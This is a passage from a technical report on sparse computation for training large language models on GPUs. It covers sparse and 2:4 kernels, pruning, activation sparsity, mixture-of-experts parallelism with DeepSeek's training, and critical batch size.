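An H100's ordinary cores have a 32-bit peak of 67 TFLOP/s. A sparse kernel that reached 27% of this peak, as one did on the V100, would run at 18 TFLOP/s. A dense BF16 multiplication at 70% of the tensor cores' peak runs at 692 TFLOP/s. The sparse kernel would therefore be faster only if more than 97.4% of the sparse matrix's entries were zeros, or 98.7% if the dense multiplication used FP8. The same calculation for the V100 gives 95%. The threshold has risen because tensor cores have sped up more than ordinary cores.

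The next table applies these rates to a 16,384×16,384 weight matrix with 16-bit values. With seven tokens, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the last row gives the reading time.

| | Dense | 90% zeros, in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 537 MB | 107 MB |
| Arithmetic for 8,192 tokens | 4.4×10^12 FLOP | 0.44×10^12 FLOP |
| Time for 8,192 tokens | 6.4 ms | 24 ms |
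| Minimum time for 7 tokens | 160 µs | 32 µs |

Multiplying by the sparse matrix takes almost four times as long as multiplying by the dense one when there are 8,192 tokens, even though it needs a fifth of the memory and a tenth of the arithmetic. With seven tokens, it could be up to five times as fast, because the time then depends on how many bytes the GPU reads. Models often process only a few tokens at a time when they generate text, but not in training. Most published speedups from sparse weights are for text generation, so they are weak evidence about training.

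### Using tensor cores on scattered zeros

Newer kernels rearrange a sparse matrix so that its non-zero values fill small blocks, which tensor cores can multiply. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) also describes hybrid kernels that send the denser parts of a matrix to the tensor cores and the rest to the ordinary cores.

*High Performance Unstructured SpMM Computation Using Tensor Cores* (Okanovic, Besta and colleagues, 2024) introduces SMaT, a library that reorders a matrix's rows so that those with non-zero values in similar positions are next to each other. It then cuts the matrix into 16×8 blocks and stores every block that has at least one non-zero value. In an 8×8 example with 2×2 blocks, reordering reduced the number of blocks from 13 to 7 and the stored zeros from 28 to 4. On real matrices the reduction was at most about 2.5-fold, and efficient use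 of the tensor cores contributed more to the speed.

*cuTeSpMM* (Xiang, Asudeh and colleagues, 2025) takes 16 rows at a time, packs together the columns that contain non-zero values, and cuts the result into 16×4 bricks. It stores only each brick's non-zero values and a 64-bit mask that marks their positions. This saves memory, but the kernel fills in the zeros just before the tensor cores use the brick, so the tensor cores still multiply them. The speed therefore depends on how full the bricks are. Xiang and colleagues expect little benefit if the bricks are less than 12.5% full on average, which was true of 666 of their 1,099 test matrices. In a matrix with 90% zeros at random positions, the bricks would be 12.3% full, just below that threshold.

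*AsyncSparse* (Liu, Pu and Zhang, 2026) presents kernels for the H100, which has a special unit that copies whole blocks of data into SRAM while the threads do other work. For matrices in 64×64 blocks, switching from ordinary cores to tensor cores raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.63 TFLOP/s. Using the copying unit raised it to 2.37, and assigning some threads to fetch and others to multiply raised it to 6.44. Fetching data faster therefore helped more than multiplying faster. The copying unit cannot look up scattered rows from a list of column numbers, so the second kernel, which packs columns together, must use ordinary threads to fetch the dense matrix.

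| Kernel | GPU | Test matrices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaT | A100 | 9, all with over 99.6% zeros | 2.6 times as fast as DASP, another sparse library, and 16 times as fast as cuSPARSE |
| cuTeSpMM | A100 and RTX 4090 | 1,099 | Much faster than the best ordinary-core kernel if the bricks are over 25% full, otherwise similar |
| AsyncSparse | H100 | 414 | 1.47 times as fast as AccSpMM, an earlier tensor-core kernel, and 6.24 times as fast as cuSPARSE |

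The test matrices come from SuiteSparse, a public collection of mainly scientific and engineering problems, and the baselines are all other sparse kernels. For a language model, the comparison with dense multiplication matters more. Okanovic and colleagues tested this only on artificial matrices with all the non-zero values in a band along the diagonal, which fill the blocks almost completely. When the dense matrix had 8 columns, SMaT was faster than NVIDIA's dense library if more than 78% of the sparse matrix's values were zero. With 128 columns, which use the tensor cores better, it was faster only above 96%. SMaT was slower than cuSPARSE on a circuit-simulation matrix, where most of its blocks held a single non-zero value.

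Liu and colleagues' fastest result was an average of 23.5 TFLOP/s, on matrices with at least 1% non-zero values. At that speed, sparse multiplication would still beat the dense BF16 multiplication only when more than about 97% of the values were zero, although their kernel used a 32-bit format and a BF16 version might be faster. They also made Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, process a 64,000-token prompt 2.66 times as fast by deleting a random 90% of the blocks in its feed-forward weights and adding sparse attention. They disregarded accuracy, and the model would no longer work after these changes, so the figure is an upper limit on the speedup.

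Larger blocks make sparse multiplication faster. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a layer from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with only 5% of the values in its sparse matrix non-zero. Multiplication was far slower than dense when the zeros were scattered. PyTorch's standard block-sparse code was also slower than dense, but by less. A custom kernel was 1.49 times as fast as dense with 16×16 blocks and 2.33 times as fast with 64×64 blocks. However, Gale and colleagues warn that forcing the non-zero values into blocks can make a model considerably worse. Mixture-of-experts models use even larger blocks, each of which is a whole sub-network.

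### Two zeros in every four values

Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported one sparse pattern, 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive values may be non-zero. If the weights are (0, 3, 0, −1) and the inputs are (5, 6, 7, 8), the GPU stores only the weights 3 and −1, each with a 2-bit position. The tensor core uses these positions to select the inputs 6 and 8, then calculates 3×6 − 1×8 = 10 with two multiply-accumulates instead of four. Every group of four weights takes the same amount of work, so the work is even across rows. This pattern doubles the H100's peak BF16 throughput to 1,979 TFLOP/s.

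Storing the positions of the nonzero weights adds one bit per original weight, so memory falls by less than half, from 16 bits per weight to 9, from 8 to 5, or from 4 to 3. Only one of the two matrices being multiplied can be sparse.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) timed multiplications with the layer sizes of Llama-3.1-8B on three NVIDIA GPUs. The table gives the speed of multiplying with 2:4 weights relative to dense ones for batches of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

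| Comparison | L40S | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit 2:4 and 16-bit dense | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| FP8 2:4 and FP8 dense | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 16-bit 2:4 and FP8 dense | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Switching from 16 bits to FP8 gave a larger speedup than adding 2:4 sparsity on every GPU, and caused 5 to 16 times less error. 2:4 sparsity drops the two smallest values in each group of four, which removes about 13% of the total squared size of normally distributed weights. Storing the remaining values more precisely does not recover this loss. 2:4 sparsity is therefore worth considering only once a model already uses the lowest precision its hardware supports.

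The speedup also depends on the size of the multiplication. Using the layers of a small Llama model in 8-bit integers on an A100, *SlideSparse* (2026) measured sparse multiplication at 1.16 times dense speed for 64 tokens and 1.88 times for 4,096 tokens. On a vision transformer, *Mind the Approximation* (2026) found that 2:4 weights ran at 0.8 times dense speed on an A100 and half dense speed on an H100, even though they need half the arithmetic.

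Accuracy suffers badly unless the model gets further training. Qin tested Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 on 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions:

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models, which were trained on different data, have almost the same perplexity, but one solved twice as many problems, so perplexity is a poor test of whether a sparse model has recovered. On an H100, the better one processed prompts 27% faster than the dense FP8 model and generated text 16–18% faster.

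Some larger models lose less. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) applied 2:4 sparsity to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B without retraining. The average score on four hard benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with the best standard method and to 19.0 with another. When they made only half of these weights 2:4 sparse and carefully chose which to leave dense, the average was 70.8. Their partly sparse models generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as dense ones on a B200.

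Lee and colleagues report that AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips also support the 2:4 pattern. NVIDIA still supports it, but its Blackwell chips (such as the B200 and GB300) require a stricter version for 4-bit numbers, in which the non-zero values come in adjacent pairs. Qin found this 1.4 times as fast as dense NVFP4. After retraining on a billion tokens, however, the sparse model solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense NVFP4 model. In 2026 the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed its 2:4 code because few people used it.

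### 2:4 sparsity during training

Using the pattern in training is harder because the backward pass multiplies by the transposed weight matrix. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), the groups of four must lie along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. This is the input dimension in the forward pass and the output dimension in the backward pass. A matrix with the pattern along one dimension usually lacks it along the other.

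*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method developed at Meta that avoids the conflict. A feed-forward network with two weight matrices needs six multiplications per training step. Two of them use 2:4 weights, one matrix in the forward pass and the other in the backward pass, so each matrix needs the pattern in only one direction. The other four use sparse activations. Because the set of zeroed weights can change at every step, the method reduces weights to zero gradually. The GPUs must also store the dense weights, so the method reduces arithmetic but not the memory used for weights.

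When Madhyastha and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with sparse steps only, it averaged 50.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for the dense model. (Their table lists the sparse average as 46.7%, which does not match the six scores beside it.) The model matched the dense one when the second half of its training used dense steps. A seven-billion-parameter model needed 38,000 dense steps after 10,000 sparse ones.

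The paper reports speedups of 1.35 for the smaller model and 1.39 for the larger one, calculated from measurements of single multiplications rather than timings of whole training runs. The 1.39 figure is inconsistent with the reported number of steps. Because 38,000 of the 48,000 steps were dense, the speedup could not exceed 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. Using the paper's own estimate that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, the speedup would be 1.13.

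One estimate is that 2:4 sparsity throughout the feed-forward networks would speed up training by a factor of 1.2 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If the example run got the same speedup and used sparsity at every training step, it would need 2.0 million GPUs instead of 2.4 million. The GPUs would still have to exchange the same activations and gradients, but in less time, and the evidence on accuracy only covers models with up to seven billion parameters.

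### Pruned models

Pruning deletes weights from a trained model, usually the ones that affect its output least. It cannot reduce the compute used to train the model, but it can make the model smaller and faster to run. The speedups are largest when the GPU processes few tokens at a time and spends most of its time reading weights.

Even then, the gain is often much smaller than the share of zeros suggests. *Celty* (2026) reports that Flash-LLM, a kernel for pruned language models, is only 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's dense library on a 4,096×4,096 layer with 70% zeros. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (2026) presents a newer H100 kernel that was up to 1.81 times as fast as Flash-LLM at 50% zeros in tests representing small-batch text generation.

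*UnionSparse* (2026) compared sparse and dense 4-bit multiplication on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. Its sparse kernel was on average 1.56 times as fast as CUTLASS, NVIDIA's code for dense matrices. In a related test with 2-bit weights, the advantage over another dense NVIDIA library narrowed when the batch reached 32, because dense kernels use the tensor cores better with larger batches. Okanovic and colleagues measured the same shift towards dense multiplication between 8 and 128 columns.

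### Zeros in the activations

Activations can be sparse even if the weights are dense. In a feed-forward network that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, more than 90% of the activations may be zero without harming the model. Each zero makes one row of the next weight matrix unnecessary for that token. When the GPU processes a single token, it can skip reading about 90% of the matrix.

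Batching removes most of this saving in memory traffic, because different tokens have zeros in different places. If the zeros are independent, the chance that a row can be skipped for a whole batch of 16 tokens is 0.9^16, or 19%. For 128 tokens it is about one in 700,000. Real activations are not independent, but training handles thousands of tokens at once, so the GPU still needs nearly every row. The zeros can then save arithmetic only if the kernel can skip them inside the matrix.

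Madhyastha and colleagues deal with this by using a small router to decide which neurons each token uses, then placing tokens that use the same neurons next to each other. In each strip of rows, the GPU might keep only 4 of every 16 columns and then apply 2:4 sparsity to those four. This leaves one value in eight, in a pattern that tensor cores can process. In their tests, multiplications in this format were up to seven times as fast as dense ones. However, the router restricts which neurons a token can use, and training with the router alone raised the loss from 2.758 to 2.789.

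*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) allows the zeros to be in any position. Its H100 code for training and text generation compresses the activations in the same kernel that calculates them, which avoids a separate pass through memory.

Celty combines sparse weights with sparse activations. With half the weights and half the activations set to zero, LLaMA-2-13B generated text 2.28 times as fast as with NVIDIA's dense library. However, its perplexity rose from 4.9 to 7.2, which is a large loss of quality. A lower-precision format might provide the same speedup with less damage.

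### Hardware for scattered zeros

Chip designers could add circuits that skip zeros in any position. Celty proposes a small change to a GPU's ordinary cores that would increase chip area by less than 0.1%. When generating text for one user, with 70% of both weights and activations equal to zero, the modified cores would run at an estimated speed of up to 5.3 times that of the dense library. Tensor cores are mostly idle in that setting anyway. Training would need a circuit that can skip scattered zeros and still match the speed of tensor cores on large batches.

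Sparse software is also hard to move between chips. *AscSpMM* (2026), which presents a sparse kernel for Huawei's Ascend processors, points out that kernels for NVIDIA's tensor cores depend on how GPU threads share memory and work together. Ascend chips have separate units for matrices and for vectors, so they need a different kernel design.

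## Mixture-of-experts models: sparsity that GPUs can use

Scattered zeros slow a GPU down because it has to locate every nonzero value. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead skips whole sub-networks, leaving dense multiplications large enough for tensor cores.

### The router and the experts

An MoE layer replaces a transformer layer's feed-forward network with many separate ones, the experts. A router, which is a small matrix trained with the rest of the model, gives each token a score for every expert and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output for a token x is

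y = sum of p_e·f_e(x) over the k selected experts,

where f_e(x) is an expert's output and p_e is a weight derived from its score. Many models add a shared expert that processes every token. Attention works as in a dense model.

If a model has E experts to choose from, its two parameter counts are

total = P_always + E × P_expert,
active = P_always + k × P_expert.

P_always is the number of parameters that every token uses, and P_expert is the number in one expert per layer, summed over all layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers has 384 selectable experts with 66 million parameters each, and a token uses six of them per layer. The selectable experts contain 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 24 billion of the 49 billion that a token uses.

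Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, compare 20 published designs, including these:

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 256 | 8 + 1 shared | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
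| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 128 | 1 + 1 shared | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 + 1 shared | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 + 2 shared | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Arithmetic grows with the number of active parameters, but memory, gradient exchange and optimiser updates grow with the total number. Tao and colleagues call the last three the capacity tax. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 26 terabytes of memory, excluding activations, compared with 0.8 terabytes for a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token.

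### An expert layer as a block-sparse matrix

Suppose six tokens each go to one of three experts. The software sorts the tokens by expert and places the experts' inner neurons side by side as columns. The activations then form this matrix:

| | Expert A's neurons | Expert B's neurons | Expert C's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1, 4 and 5 | dense block | zeros | zeros |
| Token 2 | zeros | dense block | zeros |
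| Tokens 3 and 6 | zeros | zeros | dense block |

The GPU computes each dense block as an ordinary matrix multiplication. With 64 experts and each token sent to one, more than 98% of the matrix is zeros, but the GPU can skip them without looking up a position for each value. In training, a block typically has thousands of rows and columns, so it contains many full tensor-core tiles.

The difficulty is that the blocks have different heights, because some experts receive more tokens than others. Earlier software multiplied all the blocks in one batch, which required them to be the same size. It therefore gave every expert a fixed capacity:

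capacity = (tokens ÷ experts) × capacity factor.

The software dropped any tokens beyond an expert's capacity, so those tokens skipped the layer, and it filled unused capacity with zeros. In *MegaBlocks*, Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) measured how much dropping tokens hurt small models with 64 experts per layer. With a capacity factor of 1, the experts lowered the loss by 0.15 compared with a dense model. When no tokens were dropped, they lowered it by 0.26, but the padding this required more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers.

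MegaBlocks avoids heavy padding without dropping tokens. It builds each expert's block from as many 128×128 pieces as the expert needs, so it adds zeros only up to the next multiple of 128 tokens. It stores one position number for all 16,384 values in a piece. A second list of positions lets the backward pass read the matrix in transposed order without copying it. In 18 multiplications taken from training, its kernels averaged 98.6% of the speed of NVIDIA's dense library on equal-sized blocks.

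On eight A100s, MegaBlocks reached a given loss 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as dense training. It was also 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast as the best token-dropping setup in Tutel, Microsoft's MoE library. The MoE models had at most 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed so much memory for its weights that Gale and colleagues had to halve the microbatch, which slowed its training.

Current software usually runs a grouped multiplication, a single kernel that multiplies each expert's tokens by that expert's weights, however many tokens each expert receives. Older code copied the token counts to the server's CPU to set the sizes of the multiplications, and the GPU had to wait. Olmo-core, the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, now keeps the counts on the GPU. Fan and colleagues also reserve a fixed amount of memory for the tokens that reach each GPU, which lets them record a training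 step once and replay it with little overhead. If more tokens arrive than fit, the software discards the attempt and repeats the batch in a slower mode.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs, so each GPU must send its token vectors to the GPUs that hold the selected experts. This all-to-all exchange is called dispatch. After the experts process the tokens, a second all-to-all exchange, called combine, returns the results. The backward pass needs two similar exchanges for the gradients.

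Each token goes to at most k GPUs, so traffic per GPU stays below a fixed limit as the group grows. Expert-parallel groups can therefore be much larger than tensor-parallel groups, where traffic per GPU grows if each added GPU brings its own tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a test of whether GPUs can fully overlap these exchanges with arithmetic, so that they add no time. For one token and one expert, a model of width h with experts of inner width d needs 6hd FLOP in the forward pass. It also transfers 3h bytes, because h numbers go to the expert at one byte each and h numbers come back at two bytes each. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOP per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Full overlap is possible if the GPU's arithmetic speed divided by its link bandwidth is at most 2d.

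| Chip and link | FP8 peak ÷ bandwidth, FLOP per byte | Transfer time ÷ arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, NVLink | 5,600 | 0.9 |
| GB300, network | 50,000 | 8.1 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 11,700 | 1.9 |

A GB300 running at peak speed could only just complete the exchanges over NVLink in the time it takes to do the arithmetic. Over the network, the exchanges would take eight times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed, and 1.7 times as long at the 1,060 TFLOP/s that Fan and colleagues measured. Rubin would need wider experts or fewer bytes per number to run at its peak.

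### Tokens per expert

In a group of EP GPUs that each contribute s tokens, every token goes to k of the E experts. With even routing, each expert receives

tokens per expert = EP·s·k/E.

Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-parameter model that has 512 experts and uses 10 per token. With 64 GPUs in a group and 8,192 tokens per GPU, each expert receives an average of 64 × 8,192 × 10 / 512 = 10,240 tokens.

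That is more than enough to keep the tensor cores busy. One of this model's expert matrices measures 3,072 by 10,240, and a GB300 working in 8-bit numbers needs about 360 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the matrix from HBM. If each GPU had only seven tokens, as in the example run with a batch of 16 million, each expert would receive about nine, and the tensor cores could reach only 3% of their peak. This MoE layer needs about 18,000 tokens across the group to give each expert 360, whereas a dense layer would need only about 360 in total.

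The requirement is much higher if each expert's weights are split among r GPUs in different NVLink domains, as in the large runs by Fan and colleagues. If F is the arithmetic speed, B the bandwidth and b the number of bytes per weight, one forward multiplication takes as long as fetching its weights when

tokens per expert = b(1 − 1/r)F/(2B).

With 8-bit weights, r = 8 and a speed of 1,060 TFLOP/s, this is about 4,600 tokens. At 10,240 tokens, the multiplication takes 2.2 times as long as the transfer, so the transfer can finish while the multiplication is running.

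The shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran 1.6 times as fast with two sequences per GPU as with one. Its expert weights were split four ways, which puts this threshold at about 4,000 tokens per expert. Each expert received 4,096 tokens with one sequence, close to the threshold, and 8,192 with two. The second sequence probably helped partly by hiding more of the time spent transferring weights, and partly by making multiplications more efficient and requiring the other weights to be fetched less often.

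### Uneven routing

A router trained without load balancing tends to send more tokens to some experts than to others. The other GPUs in a group then wait for the one with the most tokens. If one GPU receives twice the average, the expert computation takes about twice as long as it would with an even split. In a profile, the expert multiplications last longer on some GPUs than on others, and the less busy GPUs spend the difference waiting in the combine exchange. The overloaded GPU may also run out of memory.

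The usual remedy is a balancing loss, an extra penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. If the penalty is too strong, it makes the model worse. Tao and colleagues also describe a case they call token gerrymandering, in which the balancing loss fell while the imbalance grew. Engineers should therefore monitor how many tokens each expert receives as well as the penalty.

This problem often doesn't show up in benchmarks. Fan and colleagues forced even routing in many of their smaller comparisons, and Tao and colleagues used random routing in one of theirs. The 12,288-GPU run did not force even routing, so its speed is a better guide to real training.

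### How DeepSeek trained V3 on restricted hardware

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives NVLink's bandwidth as 160 GB/s, about a third of the H100's nominal bandwidth, and that of the InfiniBand network between servers as 50 GB/s. Each server held only eight GPUs, so the engineers spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and did not use tensor parallelism. Most dispatch and combine traffic crossed the network, and communication took about as long as computation.

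They first reduced network traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. A token's vector crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs. Because NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network, a token could use 3.2 experts per server on average without further delay. The same network traffic could therefore have supported 13 experts per token instead of eight.

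They then used DualPipe to overlap the remaining traffic with computation. This schedule pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so one can calculate while the other communicates. It stores two copies of each GPU's share of the parameters, which fit in memory because the experts were spread across so many GPUs. On each GPU, 20 of the 132 SMs handled communication and were unavailable for arithmetic.

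DeepSeek balanced the experts by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every update, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones by a fixed step. The bias affected only which experts the router selected, and the weights p_e still came from the original scores. A very small balancing loss prevented extreme imbalance within a single sequence, and DeepSeek dropped no tokens.

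Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on this cluster. Extending the context length and later training brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. By the 6ND rule, the main run took 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so each GPU averaged about 340 TFLOP/s. This is 17% of the FP8 peak and 35% of the BF16 peak, slightly below the 38–43% that Meta reached on H100s with a dense model and faster NVLink.

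Llama 3.1 405B took almost 12 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed other open models of the time. The two models also differed in their data and other design choices, so sparsity does not explain the whole difference.

### What DeepSeek-V4 changed

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, three times the compute used for V3. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and redesigned the parallel layout to keep training efficient.

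A new kernel combines the two exchanges with the expert multiplications and processes the experts in small waves. While the GPU works on one wave, it receives tokens for the next and returns results from the previous one. Inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong separate kernels, but this figure does not apply to training. Tao and colleagues tried a similar all-in-one kernel and did not adopt it. They found that communication can delay the calculations running beside it by more than the overlap saves, so engineers need to time the whole step.

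*DeepSeek-V4* also describes sending expert gradients in 16 bits to halve their traffic. In the first three MoE layers, a fixed rule assigns experts according to the token's identity, instead of a learned selection.

V3's training had no loss spike that required going back to an earlier state, but V4's had repeated spikes, which DeepSeek's engineers traced to extreme values in the MoE layers. Routing seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to select experts using slightly older weights, which breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the model. This made each step take about 20% longer, so the software switched it on only for a while after a spike. Limiting the size of certain activations also helped. DeepSeek cannot yet fully explain why the two remedies work.

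### How much compute sparsity saves

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a loss formula to MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters:

L = a/N^0.105 + b/D^0.207 + c/(1−S)^0.125 + j/((1−S)^0.557·N^0.170·G^0.951) + e.

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and S the inactive share of the parameters. G is the number of experts needed to match the width of a standard feed-forward network. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

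The table shows the formula's results for a budget of 3.3×10^21 FLOP with G = 4, using the model size that gives the lowest loss at each level of sparsity. The last two columns compare each model with a half-active model trained to the same loss.

| Active share | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Reduction in compute | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 billion | 3.0 billion | 190 billion | – | – |
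| 10% | 18 billion | 1.8 billion | 310 billion | 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5% | 30 billion | 1.5 billion | 370 billion | 3.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2% | 58 billion | 1.2 billion | 470 billion | 4.7-fold | 1.5-fold |

Each step towards a sparser model saves less compute than the last. Going from 50% to 10% active parameters cuts the compute 2.6-fold, while the same fivefold step from 10% to 2% cuts it only 1.8-fold and more than triples the number of parameters to store. Sparser models also need more text. The savings are relative to a model with half its parameters active because the trends that Sarkar and colleagues report start at that level. Those trends match the earlier *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), in which sparser models also had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss for the same compute.

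It is unclear whether the savings persist in much larger runs. The formula includes a penalty for sparsity, c/(1−S)^0.125, that does not shrink as models grow. Extrapolated to 2×10^28 FLOP, it gives a model with 5% active parameters a slightly higher loss than one with 50% active. This is weak evidence against sparsity, because the run would be millions of times larger than the fitted ones and the data do not determine the penalty's size separately from the formula's other terms. But Tao and colleagues cite a 2024 scaling law that predicts a growing advantage for MoE models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. In those cases, the loss would fall at the same rate as for a dense model, but from a lower starting point.

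*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites work showing that models with the same training loss can differ greatly in reasoning ability, and that extra experts help a model memorise more than they help it reason. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best learning rate and batch size change with the active share, so comparisons that reuse a dense model's settings can put the sparse model at a disadvantage.

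### Why the NVLink domain limits sparsity

For a fixed number of FLOP, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest model in its range. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added a hardware model that predicts each design's utilisation. For a five-day run on 32 B200s, the best design by FLOP alone left 98.5% of its parameters inactive, but the cluster could not complete the planned compute for any design with more than 96% inactive. The best design for the cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design trained for the same five days. By their formula, lowering the loss that much would otherwise take about 1.5 times the compute.

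The tokens-per-expert formula shows how the NVLink domain enters. Rearranged, it gives the largest ratio of experts to experts used:

E/k = EP·s ÷ (tokens needed per expert).

Expert parallelism works best within one domain, so the domain's size limits EP. Memory limits s. If 64 GPUs each process 8,192 tokens and each expert needs 4,600 tokens to hide weight transfers over the network, E/k can be at most about 110. In a server of eight GPUs, the limit would be only 14. DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 32, which helps explain why its engineers spread experts over eight servers and worked so hard on network traffic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a ratio of 64.

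Keeping all the expert weights inside the domain avoids the weight transfers, so about 360 tokens per expert are enough, but memory becomes the limit. Even if the optimiser data is spread over many racks, the 16-bit weights and gradients take 4 bytes per parameter. The 21 terabytes of HBM in a GB300 rack can therefore hold at most 5 trillion parameters, which leaves no room for activations. Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit by placing different layers on different racks.

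An MoE version of the example run with the same 13 trillion active parameters and a 5% active share would have 260 trillion parameters in total. One copy of the model would fill at least 50 such racks, or 3,600 GPUs, so 2.4 million GPUs could hold about 670 copies. A zero-bubble pipeline with 50 stages needs at least 99 microbatches. If each microbatch were a single sequence of 8,192 tokens shared by a whole rack, each expert would receive about 400 tokens, barely enough to keep the tensor cores busy. Even then, the batch across all copies would contain 540 million tokens, 34 times as many as Meta's largest batch for Llama 3.1 405B.

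## How large a batch can be, and how often GPUs must synchronise

The mixture-of-experts version of the example run needs 540 million tokens per update to keep its GPUs busy. A batch that large is worthwhile only if each update improves the model enough to justify using that many tokens.

Updates have to run one after another, but the GPUs can process all the tokens within a batch at the same time. If doubling the batch halves the number of updates, more of the work can run in parallel without training on more text in total. This stops working at the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch hardly reduces the number of updates and most of the extra text is wasted.

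### Why the benefit runs out

A batch gives an estimate of the true gradient G, the average over all possible training text. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the typical error. Once the estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch adds little, because even an exact gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. If the optimiser moves too far, the loss starts to rise again.

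McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a formula in 2018. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how it curves, and let Σ be the covariance of the gradients from single examples. If the optimiser moves the weights by η times a gradient estimated from B examples, the loss falls on average by about

η|G|² − ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of curvature and noise. With the best choice of η, the fall is

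(largest possible fall)/(1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

A batch of size B_noise makes half as much progress per update as an exact gradient. A batch a tenth of that size makes 9% as much, and one ten times larger makes 91%. If the loss curves equally in all directions, H cancels out of B_noise, leaving tr(Σ)/|G|², the gradient noise scale. Engineers can estimate this by comparing gradients from small and large batches.

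The same reasoning gives the number of updates and tokens needed to reach a given loss:

updates = S_min(1 + B_crit/B), tokens = D_min(1 + B/B_crit).

S_min and D_min are the smallest possible numbers of updates and tokens, and B_crit = D_min/S_min is the critical batch size.

| Batch ÷ critical size | Updates ÷ minimum | Tokens ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
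| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |

The noise scale predicts the limit poorly in practice. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam and may have very uneven curvature. On two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they measured directly.

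### Measurements of the critical size

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the updates needed to reach the same loss at each batch size. They define the critical size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more updates than perfect scaling would. By the formula above, this is about a fifth of the critical size defined by McCandlish and colleagues, at which training needs twice the minimum amount of text.

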